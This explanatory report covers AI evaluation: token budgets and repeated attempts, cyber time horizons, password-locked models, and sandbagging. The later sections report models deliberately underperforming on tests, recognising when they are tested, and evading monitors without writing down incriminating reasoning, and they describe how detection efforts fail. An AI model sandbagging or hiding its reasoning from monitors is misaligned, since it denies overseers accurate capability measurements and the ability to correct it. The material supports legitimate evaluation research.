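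Grading is another source of error, because each extra submission gives a faulty grader another chance to pass a wrong answer. This hardly matters on Humanity's Last Exam, where the team checked the grading model against two stronger ones and found one wrong answer marked as correct out of 2,186. The HealthBench grader was much less accurate. It scored about 17% of answers more than 0.2 too high, on a scale where full marks are 1, and about as many too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out on average, but they don't when only the best of several attempts counts, so some of the benefit of repeated attempts on HealthBench probably comes from grading errors.

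### One long attempt or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one attempt that could use the full budget with ten attempts that could each use a tenth of it. A task counted as solved if any attempt solved it.

| Benchmark | Total tokens | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten start to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
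| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Ten short attempts won by a wide margin only on the two benchmarks made up of questions answered in text. On the other three, an agent works on files or code and needs enough tokens in each attempt to make progress, so splitting a smaller budget ten ways would have lowered its scores.

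The formula overestimates the gain from repeated attempts when it is applied as if every question had the same chance of success. If each short attempt at any Humanity's Last Exam question had a 30% chance of being correct, ten attempts would solve 97% of the questions. Ten attempts actually solved 61%, so there must be many questions that the models almost never get right.

*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) measures when a long attempt stops being worth continuing. The researchers ran four agents, including Codex and Claude Code, for up to 100 million tokens on fourteen problems that have no perfect answer, such as packing shapes tightly or speeding up a program. Software scores every solution, so picking the best one requires no human judgment. The researchers converted results into Elo ratings to compare problems with different scoring scales. In this system, which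 is used in chess, a 400-point lead means winning ten games in eleven.

Every tenfold increase in the number of independent attempts adds 400 Elo points, regardless of the task. If someone makes ten attempts and a rival makes one, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best, so whoever made ten wins ten times in eleven. At small budgets, several of the four agents gained Elo faster in one long session than independent attempts would have. By the largest budgets, all four gained more slowly, so starting again would have been a better use of the tokens. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent settles early on an approach that becomes harder and harder to abandon.

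On the packing problem, a long session by an agent running Kimi K2.7 fell behind fresh starts at about 38 million tokens. With a total budget of 100 million tokens, three sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo and ten short ones by 355, which corresponds to winning about 80% and nearly 90% of comparisons. Liu and colleagues' rule, which divides the total budget by 38 million and rounds down, gives two sessions here (100/38 is 2.6), although they present the result as a success for the rule. Three was still the best of the six splits they tried, and a similar split beat both extremes on a machine-learning benchmark. But the point at which fresh starts overtook a long session on one problem didn't match the point for its whole benchmark, so users would have to measure it on their own problem first.

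More reasoning within a single answer can hurt too. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open models on 60 competition mathematics problems, with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens per problem. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell, but each problem is worth 1.7 points, so a small fall could be chance. McFadyen and colleagues limited reasoning to 16,000 tokens per model call because others had reported that accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam peaks there.

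### Cyber time horizons

A token cap affects long tasks first, so it affects time horizons more than it affects average scores. UK AISI measures time horizons on its capture-the-flag tasks at a success rate of 80%. The institute timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on estimates for the rest.

In July, UK AISI estimated that the best current models had a time horizon of roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If horizons doubled every five months at 2.5 million tokens, they would double roughly every three months at 50 million.

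The 14 hours is a rough figure, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours and only six take eight or more. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, explains that the institute keeps the cap at 2.5 million tokens partly because, without it, models succeed too often for the institute to calculate a horizon. Even with the cap, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt. The July estimate therefore depends on extending a fitted curve past the longest task. The institute's trend lines also rest on few models, so the 60% is also uncertain.

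The direction of the effect is much better supported. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates grew by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

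Longer tasks need more tokens in a fairly regular way. For 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own, UK AISI took the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to succeed and compared them with the time a skilled person would take. The relation is a power law:

tokens needed ≈ a × (human time)^β, with β between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times the tokens if β = 1, and about five times the tokens if β = 0.7. Individual tasks vary a lot around this line.

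The institute also offers a rule of thumb that agents need thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These requirements grow much faster than the institute's own exponent implies. With β = 1, a 40-hour week would need 40 times as many tokens as an hour, while the rule of thumb implies about a thousand times as many. Mythos Preview's success on tasks of eight hours or more with 2.5 million tokens also fits the exponent better.

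*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found a similar relation in mathematics. Project Euler is a website of problems solved with mathematics and programming. For most models, the tokens used per correct answer grew more slowly than the time the fastest human solvers needed, so β was below 1. The models' success rate still fell to 50% on problems that take people only a few hours. On hard problems, the models were limited more by how often they succeeded than by how many tokens each success took.

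A growing token budget doesn't necessarily mean growing waste, since longer tasks may need more tokens. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates agents that use more compute because their task is larger from agents that use more for the same task. Because a person would also charge more for a larger task, Redwood Research measures an agent's cost as a fraction of what a person would cost, and attributes a gain to extra compute only if that fraction rises.

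### What newer models do with more tokens

McFadyen and colleagues divide the progress between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two separate attempts, reliability is how often it succeeds on those tasks, and efficiency is how many output tokens a success takes. They fitted a regression for each part, and the table shows the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest, about a year later, on a task of average difficulty.

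| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Output tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | No clear change |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| Terminal-Bench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | No clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks, reliability on five, and efficiency on four. A model that can reach harder tasks benefits more from a large budget, because those tasks often need one. On the capture-the-flag tasks and Terminal-Bench, the gains in reach were concentrated on the hard tasks. However, UK AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

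Based on results like these, UK AISI warns that the gap between a model's scores at a small fixed token budget and at a large one can widen as models improve. If so, tests that keep the same cap would underestimate each new generation's performance by more than the last.

The evidence that newer models gain more from extra tokens is good in cybersecurity and mixed elsewhere. McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply each model's score rises with tokens once it has begun to solve tasks, and checked whether newer models have steeper curves. A rank correlation of 1 means that every newer model has a steeper curve, and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.94 for the capture-the-flag tasks, 0.60 for both Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath, 0.20 for SWE-Bench Pro, and close to zero for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. With six models, a correlation of at least 0.6, positive or negative,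 occurs by chance about one time in seven, so only the cybersecurity result is convincing.

The gap due to repeated attempts seems to be shrinking. The advantage of ten short attempts over one long attempt was smaller for newer models on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long attempt. Newer models also tended to gain less from resubmitting on Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench, as they got more tasks right the first time.

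Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared the highest-scoring models of each half-year on several benchmarks. Newer models could usually use more tokens before their scores stopped rising, but the gain per extra token showed no consistent trend, and returns diminished in every period. He calls part of this analysis naive, and unlike UK AISI, he compared models that hadn't all been run under identical conditions. Still, his results agree with the June paper's conclusion that the gap doesn't always widen.

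Whether the gap grows or shrinks also depends on the scale. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so the gap in pass rates has to close once a model solves nearly everything at the small budget, as Mythos Preview does on UK AISI's longest tasks. Time horizons have no upper limit, so the gap between them can keep growing. It was a little over 3 hours for the model that went from 40 minutes to 4 hours, and 12 hours for the best current models, but the ratio rose only from about six to about seven.

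### What the extra performance costs

UK AISI paid about $10 for an average run with a cap of 50 million tokens, and less than $60 for the most expensive. Many runs end before reaching the cap. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. If an expert charges $100 an hour, an assumed but plausible rate, a 14-hour task costs $1,400 to do by hand. An attacker or a company that needs the task done has little reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens, so the 50-million cap is more realistic for judging risk.

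The price per extra point still rises quickly. The step from 10 million to 50 million tokens added 8 points, so if each doubling of the budget adds the same number, going from 50 million to 100 million would add about 3 or 4. Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This is high with a tiny budget because hardly any attempt succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong.

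Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent makes 100 attempts at a hard task under each of three caps.

| Cap | Average cost per attempt | Successes in 100 | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $2 | 4 | $50 |
| Medium | $6 | 30 | $20 |
| Large | $20 | 40 | $50 |

A single attempt is most likely to succeed at the large cap, with a 40% success rate compared with 30% at the medium cap. Three independent attempts at the medium cap cost $18 and have a 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66%, chance of at least one success. They are the better choice if the user can recognise a success; otherwise, one attempt at the large cap is better.

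Users can also pay for a better model instead of extra attempts. On competition mathematics, Yang and colleagues found that the inexpensive DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 77% of the problems in one attempt, at about 5 cents per problem. With three attempts and a final step to choose among them, it solved 87% at about 18 cents. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95% in one attempt at about 10 cents. On the programming problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had little to gain from extra attempts, since it solved 99% in one attempt for about a cent, while Opus 5.5 solved 93% at about 3 cents.

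## Fine-tuning and abilities a model does not show

Extra attempts help only if the model has a reasonable chance of giving a good answer. If a habit from training leaves the model with a one in 10,000 chance of success on a task it is capable of doing, a thousand attempts will include a good answer less than 10% of the time. Fine-tuning can raise that chance directly because it changes the model's weights.

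In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies correct answers, called demonstrations, and a training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more likely. Teaching a new skill usually takes many demonstrations, but a few are sometimes enough if the model can already work out the answer and a habit gets in the way, because training only has to remove the habit. Redwood Research argues that "do not sandbag" is a simple rule that should take few examples to learn, just as very few examples are enough to stop a model refusing requests.

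This argument is hard to test on ordinary models. If fine-tuning raises a model's score, evaluators can't tell how much of the gain is new learning or how much more the model could do. To judge an elicitation method, they need a model whose ability they already know.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made such test cases by hiding an ability on purpose. They trained a strong model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The resulting password-locked model performs well only for people who have the password.

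The password mustn't help with the task itself. A prompt that included a French–English dictionary would improve a model's translations, but wouldn't show that it already knew the words. A meaningless password teaches nothing, so the score with the password shows an ability the model already had. An evaluator without the password then tries an elicitation method on the locked model. One way to express the result is

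recovered share = (score after the method − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score)

If a model scores 10% when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after fine-tuning, the method has recovered 80% of the hidden ability.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested models, mostly open ones with about seven billion parameters, on writing code, competition mathematics, explaining the mistake in a faulty program, and multiple-choice questions in many subjects. On the three tasks with long answers, training repeatedly on a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. A whole program or worked solution contains far more information than a one-letter answer and is harder to memorise.

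Demonstrations in one area also unlocked abilities in others. When the team locked a model on both code and mathematics, training on one largely restored the other, even when the two had different passwords. Training on material outside the locked areas did not restore the locked abilities well.

### Marks instead of demonstrations

If nobody can write good answers but someone can recognise them, evaluators can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its own better answers. Greenblatt and colleagues tried one version in which the model wrote 640 answers, the software trained it on the best 64, and the cycle ran 50 times.

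How much hidden performance reinforcement learning recovers depends heavily on how good the locked model is to begin with. If 20% of its 640 answers are correct, there are 128 correct answers, more than enough to fill all 64 training examples. At 2%, only about 13 are correct, so the other 51 training examples are wrong. At zero, there are no correct answers to reward. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance on code and on explaining mistakes. It did worse on mathematics, because the weak model that the locked one imitated almost never solved a problem.

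### The Elicitation Game

*The Elicitation Game*, presented at ICML in 2025, used locked models to compare fine-tuning with other methods. These included few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt; prefilling, which writes the first words of the model's answer for it to continue; and activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs.

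The researchers also built a stronger lock using circuit-breaking, a training technique that, in this case, disrupts the model's internal processing whenever the password is missing. The tests used programming problems and multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction.

| Method | Multiple-choice questions, either lock | Programming, tougher lock |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot examples | Worked fairly well | Failed |
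| Prefilled answers | Worked fairly well | Failed |
| Activation steering | Failed | Failed |
| Fine-tuning | Worked best | Worked |

Combining methods generally helped, and the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever it is possible. Outside evaluators who can only send prompts to a model on its developer's servers cannot follow this recommendation, and none of the methods open to them would have revealed the hidden programming ability.

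The type of task seems to affect prompting and fine-tuning in opposite ways. Multiple-choice answers were easier to bring out with a prompt, but Greenblatt and colleagues needed many more demonstrations to bring them out with fine-tuning. A prompt that works on a quiz may therefore not work on code.

### Four reasons for a low score

Locked models reproduce the effect of a hidden ability but not any particular cause of it. Suppose four models each find only 20% of the security faults in a set of programs, though each could find 60%.

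A model can do badly on a test of finding faults in programs for several reasons. It may refuse most of the requests, as the UK AI Security Institute's model B4 seems to have done. It may handle every program the way an average programmer would, because it learned from average programmers' work. Redwood Research calls this human imitation, and expects it to matter most on tasks where people's usual approach isn't the best one for a model. It may make little effort, giving up after a quick look or declaring the task impossible. Or it may be able to find the faults but leave them out because a high score would have consequences, such as a restriction on its use. Only this last case is sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test.

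Developers can also hide an ability. Greenblatt and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen concealing its cars' high emissions from testers, and mention it as a reason to worry that auditors could be misled. But their experiments don't model a developer who actively tries to defeat fine-tuning.

For someone who only wants the best score, the cause of the poor performance may not matter, because training on demonstrations of good work could correct all four causes. The cause does matter for deciding how far to trust the model's other results. Refusals tend to occur across many dangerous requests, so general training in helpfulness that includes some dangerous tasks will probably remove them. Redwood Research warns that sandbagging might be confined to a few important tasks, which general training could miss. If a model is caught sandbagging on one test, its scores on all the others are also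 in doubt.

### How often models do it

Models can underperform on request. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which models were tested for accuracy on general knowledge and then told to aim for a lower accuracy. It reports that models better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible to such prompts.

It is harder to find out how often models deliberately underperform, or sandbag, without being told to. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, has looked for this in many models before their release. Its *Scheming research* reports that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini sometimes sandbagged in April 2025 when this helped with their goals. That September, Apollo found a pre-release version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 strategically underperforming. In March 2026 it reported low rates for GPT-5.4, similar to those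 of its two predecessors. These summaries give no percentages, so they can't show how much sandbagging has declined, if it has.

The tests also give the model a motive to sandbag. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 sandbagged to avoid losing abilities that it needed for a long-term goal. It showed deceptive tendencies less often than o3, and the goals written into its system prompt strongly affected how deceptively it behaved. Such results show that a model will sandbag under some conditions, but they give little evidence of how often it does so on an ordinary benchmark, where nobody has given it a goal that a good score would threaten.

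A model may also underperform because it infers, rightly or wrongly, that the user wants a low score. That would be closer to obedience than to deception, but the score would be just as misleading.

Low rates are also hard to interpret because models increasingly recognise tests. Apollo Research found strong signs of this in the Sonnet 4.5 version, and the highest rate it had ever seen in Meta's Muse Spark in May 2026. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test might behave differently elsewhere. Its suspicions can also be wrong. Forkast reports that in one sandbagging test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work out what the evaluators were measuring and was completely wrong in about 70% of the samples where it did so.

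### How well evaluators detect it

Some tests for deliberate underperformance use only the pattern of scores. Psychologists check whether a patient is exaggerating a memory problem by asking multiple-choice questions. Someone who knows none of the answers will score near chance, so a much lower score suggests that the patient knows the answers and is avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives 25 correct answers on average, and 15 or fewer only about 1% of the time. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested this method on small language models told to underperform. The models didn't systematically avoid the right answers, so a below-chance test isn't a reliable way to catch them.

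*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the most thorough trial of detection so far, run by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI, and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of them locked and three harmless. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the locked ones. It could read transcripts, try prompts, and use probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity.

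The second team classified only one of the five models correctly. It rated all three harmless models more than 90% likely to be sandbagging, and named one of the two locked models as the only one fit for release. Some of the harmless models behaved oddly in ways that made their mistakes look deliberate. But one was a copy of a small, weak model with extra parts that only made it look larger. The team expected more from a model of that size, so it found the model's ordinary failures suspicious.

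The probes did better than the transcripts and prompts, and correctly flagged the locked model that the team wanted to release. They also raised false alarms, and the team didn't trust them enough to act on the warning.

After the exercise, the researchers added random noise to the models' weights, thinking this might disturb whatever was holding performance back. At the best noise level, scores rose by about 9% of their original value on tasks where a model was underperforming and by 4% where it wasn't. The difference was too small and inconsistent to tell the two kinds of model apart reliably. In models that had only been told to underperform, adding noise had typically doubled the score.

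With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, the second team got two of five right. It mainly fine-tuned models on a single demonstration from the task it was testing, which brought one of the locked models back to full performance. The team had no time to train one of the harmless models, or to try the method on the task where the other locked model underperformed. Later work showed that the method would have succeeded there too.

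Training still didn't make sandbagging easy to detect, because some harmless models improved too, one of them by 10 points on hard science questions. The team also kept the version of each model that scored highest on the evaluation itself during training, so part of these gains may be luck. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. The exercise covered only ten models, including five from a practice round, and one detection team, so it can't establish a general detection rate.

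Developers also look for sandbagging in what models write while they reason. Anthropic had a model check 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6's dangerous-ability tests for sandbagging or refusals. Anthropic thought a model was unlikely to sandbag without mentioning it in its reasoning. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that this would remain true.

Later results from OpenAI support his doubt. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, acknowledges that when OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could underperform in tests without being noticed. The model is also less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating reasoning. According to the company's fuller report, quoted in Transformer, if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it." Marcus Williams, an OpenAI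 researcher who works on monitoring, said he was very worried that Astra was sandbagging on safety tasks it didn't like.

OpenAI's evidence comes mostly from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, so the findings are mainly about what the monitors would miss. Its other tests suggest that Astra breaks security and safety rules less often than the previous model. It is still unclear how much misbehavior there is for the monitors to miss, and monitoring alone can't settle that.

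### When fine-tuning sets an upper bound

If evaluators can't reliably detect sandbagging, they can try to remove it through fine-tuning and then measure the model's performance. Redwood Research argues that the resulting score should be close to the best the model would do in use if three conditions hold. The training tasks must resemble the test tasks closely enough that a model holding back on the test would also hold back in training. Holding back must lower the model's training score, and training must remove behaviour that lowers the score. A safety margin of the kind the EU's code requires can cover a small remaining gap.

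The argument is strongest when evaluators have many similar tasks with known answers. Each of its steps has a weak point, and it can fail even without sandbagging.

Testing a fine-tuned model on held-out tasks can miss a hidden ability when there are too few tasks. Redwood Research describes a hypothetical developer with ten dangerous tasks, who trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. The model holds back on only one of the ten, secret cooperation between AI systems. If that task is in the training half, nobody scores it afterwards. If it is in the test half, the model has had no training on it, and the developer sees a reassuringly low score. Repeating the random split can't solve this. The developer needs several versions of every task, to train on some and test on the rest.

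The exercise by Taylor and colleagues supports this. One of their two locked models underperformed on almost everything, and a demonstration from one task usually raised its scores on the others. The other model underperformed on a single kind of task, and demonstrations from elsewhere had almost no effect. Greenblatt and colleagues had found much better transfer between areas, but they had locked all the areas they were trying to recover. A developer who doesn't know how widely a model underperforms should train on the task she cares about.

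A model fine-tuned on mediocre demonstrations may learn to do mediocre work. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models on demonstrations from Llama 7B, an older and less able model, the locked models became better than Llama 7B but stayed below their scores with the password, often by a wide margin. More demonstrations didn't close the gap. The researchers point out that this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, because that evaluation used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

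Human experts have the same limitation once a model can do a task better than they can, or does it differently. In RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts. An agent trained to imitate the experts might give up a strategy that suits it. Redwood Research expects this problem to be manageable for a while, because a person can spend a week preparing a demonstration of something an agent does in five minutes.

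Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but it does need a grader that can tell good answers from bad. In the cycle described earlier, a model writes 640 answers and trains on 64 of them. If 64 of the 640 are excellent and the rest are poor, a perfect grader would pick exactly the excellent ones. A grader that passes all the excellent answers but also 30% of the poor ones would let through about 173 poor answers, and a random 64 of the answers that passed would include only about 17 excellent ones. Training on that batch still helps a little, but if the grader consistently passes certain kinds of poor answers, the model will learn to write those.

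Reinforcement learning doesn't always bring out a model's hidden abilities, even with a sound grader. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that it failed to restore the abilities of some deliberately locked models, although fine-tuning on good demonstrations restored them quickly.

Neither kind of training can elicit certain abilities. Redwood Research suggests that if a model learns from its own experience over a month of work, developers may have no practical way to train it on month-long tasks, and so no way to elicit the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues add that their kind of fine-tuning doesn't help estimate what a model could do with better tools, a scaffold, or a much larger training run.

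### From locked models to natural ones

The results showing that a few demonstrations can recover a hidden ability all come from models that researchers locked deliberately. Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons this may make recovery look too easy. A natural habit of underperforming might depend on context in more complicated ways than the simple password rule a locked model can follow. The researchers had also just trained most of the locked models to do the task well with the password, so the hidden skill was probably easier to recover than a natural one would be. And a model that underperforms naturally might never produce a good answer for reinforcement learning to reward.

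One of the paper's checks suggests the locks were fragile. Training a locked model further on the weak model's poor answers should have taught it nothing, but it slightly raised the model's score on two of the four tasks.

Most of their models had learned the task before fine-tuning added the lock, so they also tested whether a lock present from the start of training would be harder to remove. They built tiny models of 18 million parameters for a made-up arithmetic-like task and trained some of them with the lock from the start. These took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but the number was still small. That is reassuring, although a model this small working on an artificial task is very different from a commercial chatbot.

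Locked models are also an imperfect test of sandbagging, because they underperform only as a trained response to a missing password. A model that decides for itself when to underperform might reveal this in its reasoning, which would make it easier to catch than the models in the auditing exercise. It might also adapt to attempts to bring out its ability. Taylor and colleagues consider both outcomes possible and urge caution about extending their success with single demonstrations to future systems. Both of their locked models were also built from the same model, Llama 3.3 70B.

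Redwood Research is somewhat more optimistic. If fine-tuning works by removing a simple tendency to hold back, it shouldn't matter much where the tendency came from. Tests on a few very different kinds of artificial underperformance would then be fairly strong evidence about natural underperformance. The Elicitation Game's two locks provide some of this evidence, since fine-tuning worked on both. But prompting worked better on one lock than the other on code tasks, so the source of the underperformance matters for some methods.

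Researchers treat a locked model's score with its password as its known ability, but that score may be only a lower bound. One of Taylor and colleagues' models scored 13 points higher on security puzzles with its password than without it. After fine-tuning on one demonstration, it scored about 35 points higher than it had without the password. By the formula above, fine-tuning recovered about 270% of the hidden ability. Some of the excess may be new learning, and some may be ability that neither the password nor the original training had brought out.

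## Absolute benchmark scores and measures relative to a frontier

A measure that compares a score with an estimated best can give odd results, such as the locked model's 270%, if the estimate is too low. An absolute score, such as 60 tasks solved out of 100, doesn't need that estimate, but it can't show whether 60 is close to the model's best or whether another model would have solved 90 for the same money.

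### Three frontiers

A frontier-relative measure gives a result as a distance from the best attainable result, or as a share of it. People use "frontier" to mean a model's own best-elicited performance, the highest score a user could reach at each cost by choosing among a set of models, or the highest score any model had reached by a given date (the state of the art).

A rival's new model can raise the state of the art overnight, but it leaves a model's own frontier where it was. Four measures are common:

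points short (the elicitation gap) = best score − typical score

share achieved = typical score / best score

regret = best score among the options a user could afford − score of the option she chose

lag = release date of the model − earliest date on which a reference model scored as high

If only one model is available, regret is the number of points by which its score falls short of that model's own best. With several models, regret also includes the points lost by picking the wrong one.

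In a hypothetical example, model A typically scores 60 on a test and can reach 75, while model B typically scores 70 and can reach 95. Both came out in October and cost the same in ordinary use. The first model to score 60 appeared in January, and the first to score 70 appeared in August.

| Measure | A | B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical score | 60 | 70 | Which model solves more tasks as people ordinarily use it? |
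| Best score | 75 | 95 | What could a determined user get? |
| Points short | 15 | 25 | How many more tasks in 100 would better use of this model solve? |
| Share achieved | 80% | 74% | How much of the model's ability do its users get? |
| Regret in ordinary use | 10 | 0 | What does choosing this model lose, compared with the best at the same price? |
| Lag | 9 months | 2 months | How long ago could the best model do this well? |

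B is better on every row except points short and share achieved, where it looks worse only because its best-elicited score is higher. A company that replaced A with B would solve ten more tasks in every hundred, but its share achieved would fall from 80% to 74%, so a manager whose bonus depended on that share would have a reason to keep A.

The result also depends on whether the measure counts successes or failures. At their best, A makes 25 errors instead of 40, which is 37.5% fewer, and B makes 5 instead of 30, which is 83% fewer. Both percentages are correct, but they sound much bigger than the 15 and 25 points they describe.

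### The best of 21 models

In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimated the frontier of a set of 21 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered every question ten times on 16 benchmarks covering programming, reasoning, medicine, factual accuracy, instruction following and agentic tasks.

Their frontier assumes a selector, which they call an oracle, that knows in advance how likely each model is to answer each question correctly. Suppose one model answers 90% of law questions and 50% of medical ones, and another answers 60% and 80%. On an equal mix, each scores 70%. A selector that sends every question to the better model for it scores 85%. In general, if μ(n, l) is the chance that model l answers question n correctly, and there are N questions, then

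frontier accuracy = (1/N) × the sum over all questions of the highest μ(n, l) among the models

To include cost, Fowler and colleagues rescale accuracy and cost to run from 0 to 1 and have the selector pick the model with the highest value of

α × accuracy − (1 − α) × cost

The selector selects by price alone when α is 0 and by accuracy alone when α is 1. Varying α between 0 and 1 traces the best accuracy available at each cost.

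Ten answers give only a rough estimate of μ, and picking the highest of 21 such estimates favours lucky models, as it did with the twenty equally good prompts. If all 21 models had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, the luckiest would get about 7.9 of its ten answers right on average, so the estimated frontier for that question would be about 79% instead of 50%.

One correction relies on this error shrinking as the number of answers grows. Suppose the uncorrected frontier is 96% with one answer per model and 93% with four, and the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers. Going from one answer to four halves the error, so the remaining error is 3 points and the true frontier is 90%. Fowler and colleagues fitted a more flexible curve because they found that the square-root pattern holds only from about 50 answers per model. Their second method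 estimates how hard each question is and how good each model is at each topic, then calculates μ from those estimates. They tested both methods on artificial data where they knew the true value, but they acknowledge that extrapolating from ten answers is uncertain.

The correction had a small effect on accuracy. It lowered the average frontier from 89.4% to 88.8%, and the largest drop was from 53.6% to 49.1%, on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench. The effect on cost was larger, as the uncorrected method had underestimated the selector's cost at 5.4 cents a question instead of 8.3.

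### What the 54% measures

For each benchmark, Fowler and colleagues compared the selector with the single model that had the highest average score on that benchmark. Those top models averaged 82.4%, and the selector averaged 88.8%. They report an average error reduction of 54%.

The average error rate fell by less, from 17.6% to 11.2%, a cut of 36%. The 54% is the average of the percentage cuts on each of the 16 benchmarks, which gives a lot of weight to benchmarks where the models already scored close to 100%. On a set of Python problems, accuracy rose from 97.4% to 99.5%, which counts as an 80% cut in errors. On BigCodeBench, it rose from 35.8% to 49.1%, over six times as many points, but this counts as a 21% cut.

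On eight of the 16 benchmarks, the top model scored above 90%. The average cut was 69% on those eight and 39% on the other eight. Both ways of averaging are valid, but a user whose top model fails one question in three should expect a cut closer to the lower figure, even with a perfect selector.

Fowler and colleagues also found that a selector could match the top model's accuracy at an average saving of 85%. This result seems more useful in practice, since many questions are easy enough for a cheap model. But it again assumes that the selector always identifies those questions correctly. RouteLLM, a real system that Fowler and colleagues cite, learned to send easy questions to cheaper models and cut costs by up to half.

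### What the 82% measures

The larger figure comes from a more generous setup, in which each of the 21 models answers every question ten times and a perfect judge, which costs nothing, picks out a correct answer if there is one. Average accuracy rises to 95.2%. The average error reduction is 82%, while the average error rate falls by 73%, from 17.6% to 4.8%.

The average cost per question for this figure rises from 17 cents to $9.34, about 55 times as much, although the abstract describes the comparison as being at matched cost. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 the cost rises from $2.61 to $122.89. With a single answer from each model and the same perfect judge, the error reduction is 66% and the cost is 93 cents. Fowler and colleagues expect that a system that stopped asking once it had a right answer could get the same gains much more cheaply. That seems likely, but such a system would still need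 the judge.

These scores depend heavily on the perfect judge. Accuracy reaches 100% on five benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. With 210 answers to a question that has only a few options, the right one will nearly always be among them, even if the models are guessing. As with the twenty diagnoses, someone still has to recognise it, and unless software can check the answers, a judge that never made a mistake would have to know the right one already.

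In *The Capability Frontier: Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance*, the top models averaged 82.4% on benchmarks, 12.8 points below the frontier's 95.2%, so the benchmarks missed about 13% of the frontier's score. The 82% in the title can't be a share of total performance. If benchmark scores showed only 18% of what models can do, the top models' real average would be 82.4 / 0.18, or about 458%, which is impossible on a test scored out of 100%.

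The title makes sense only if it refers to errors. An abstract of *The Capability Frontier* on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, supports this reading, since it describes its similar 54% figure as an "average accuracy improvement (reduction in error rate)". An 82% cut in errors can mean going from 90% correct to 98.2%, or from 50% to 91%. The phrase "model performance" is still misleading, because the performance is that of 21 models and a hypothetical judge.

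No deployed system can choose as well as either selector, because it has to guess from the question which model will do best or judge the answers itself. Fowler and colleagues accept that their frontier "is not a deployment strategy", although in their introduction they call the gains achievable today. The frontier is a ceiling for any system that chooses among these models and setups. The ceiling may be slightly too low for agents, because the selector had to keep the same model for a whole task.

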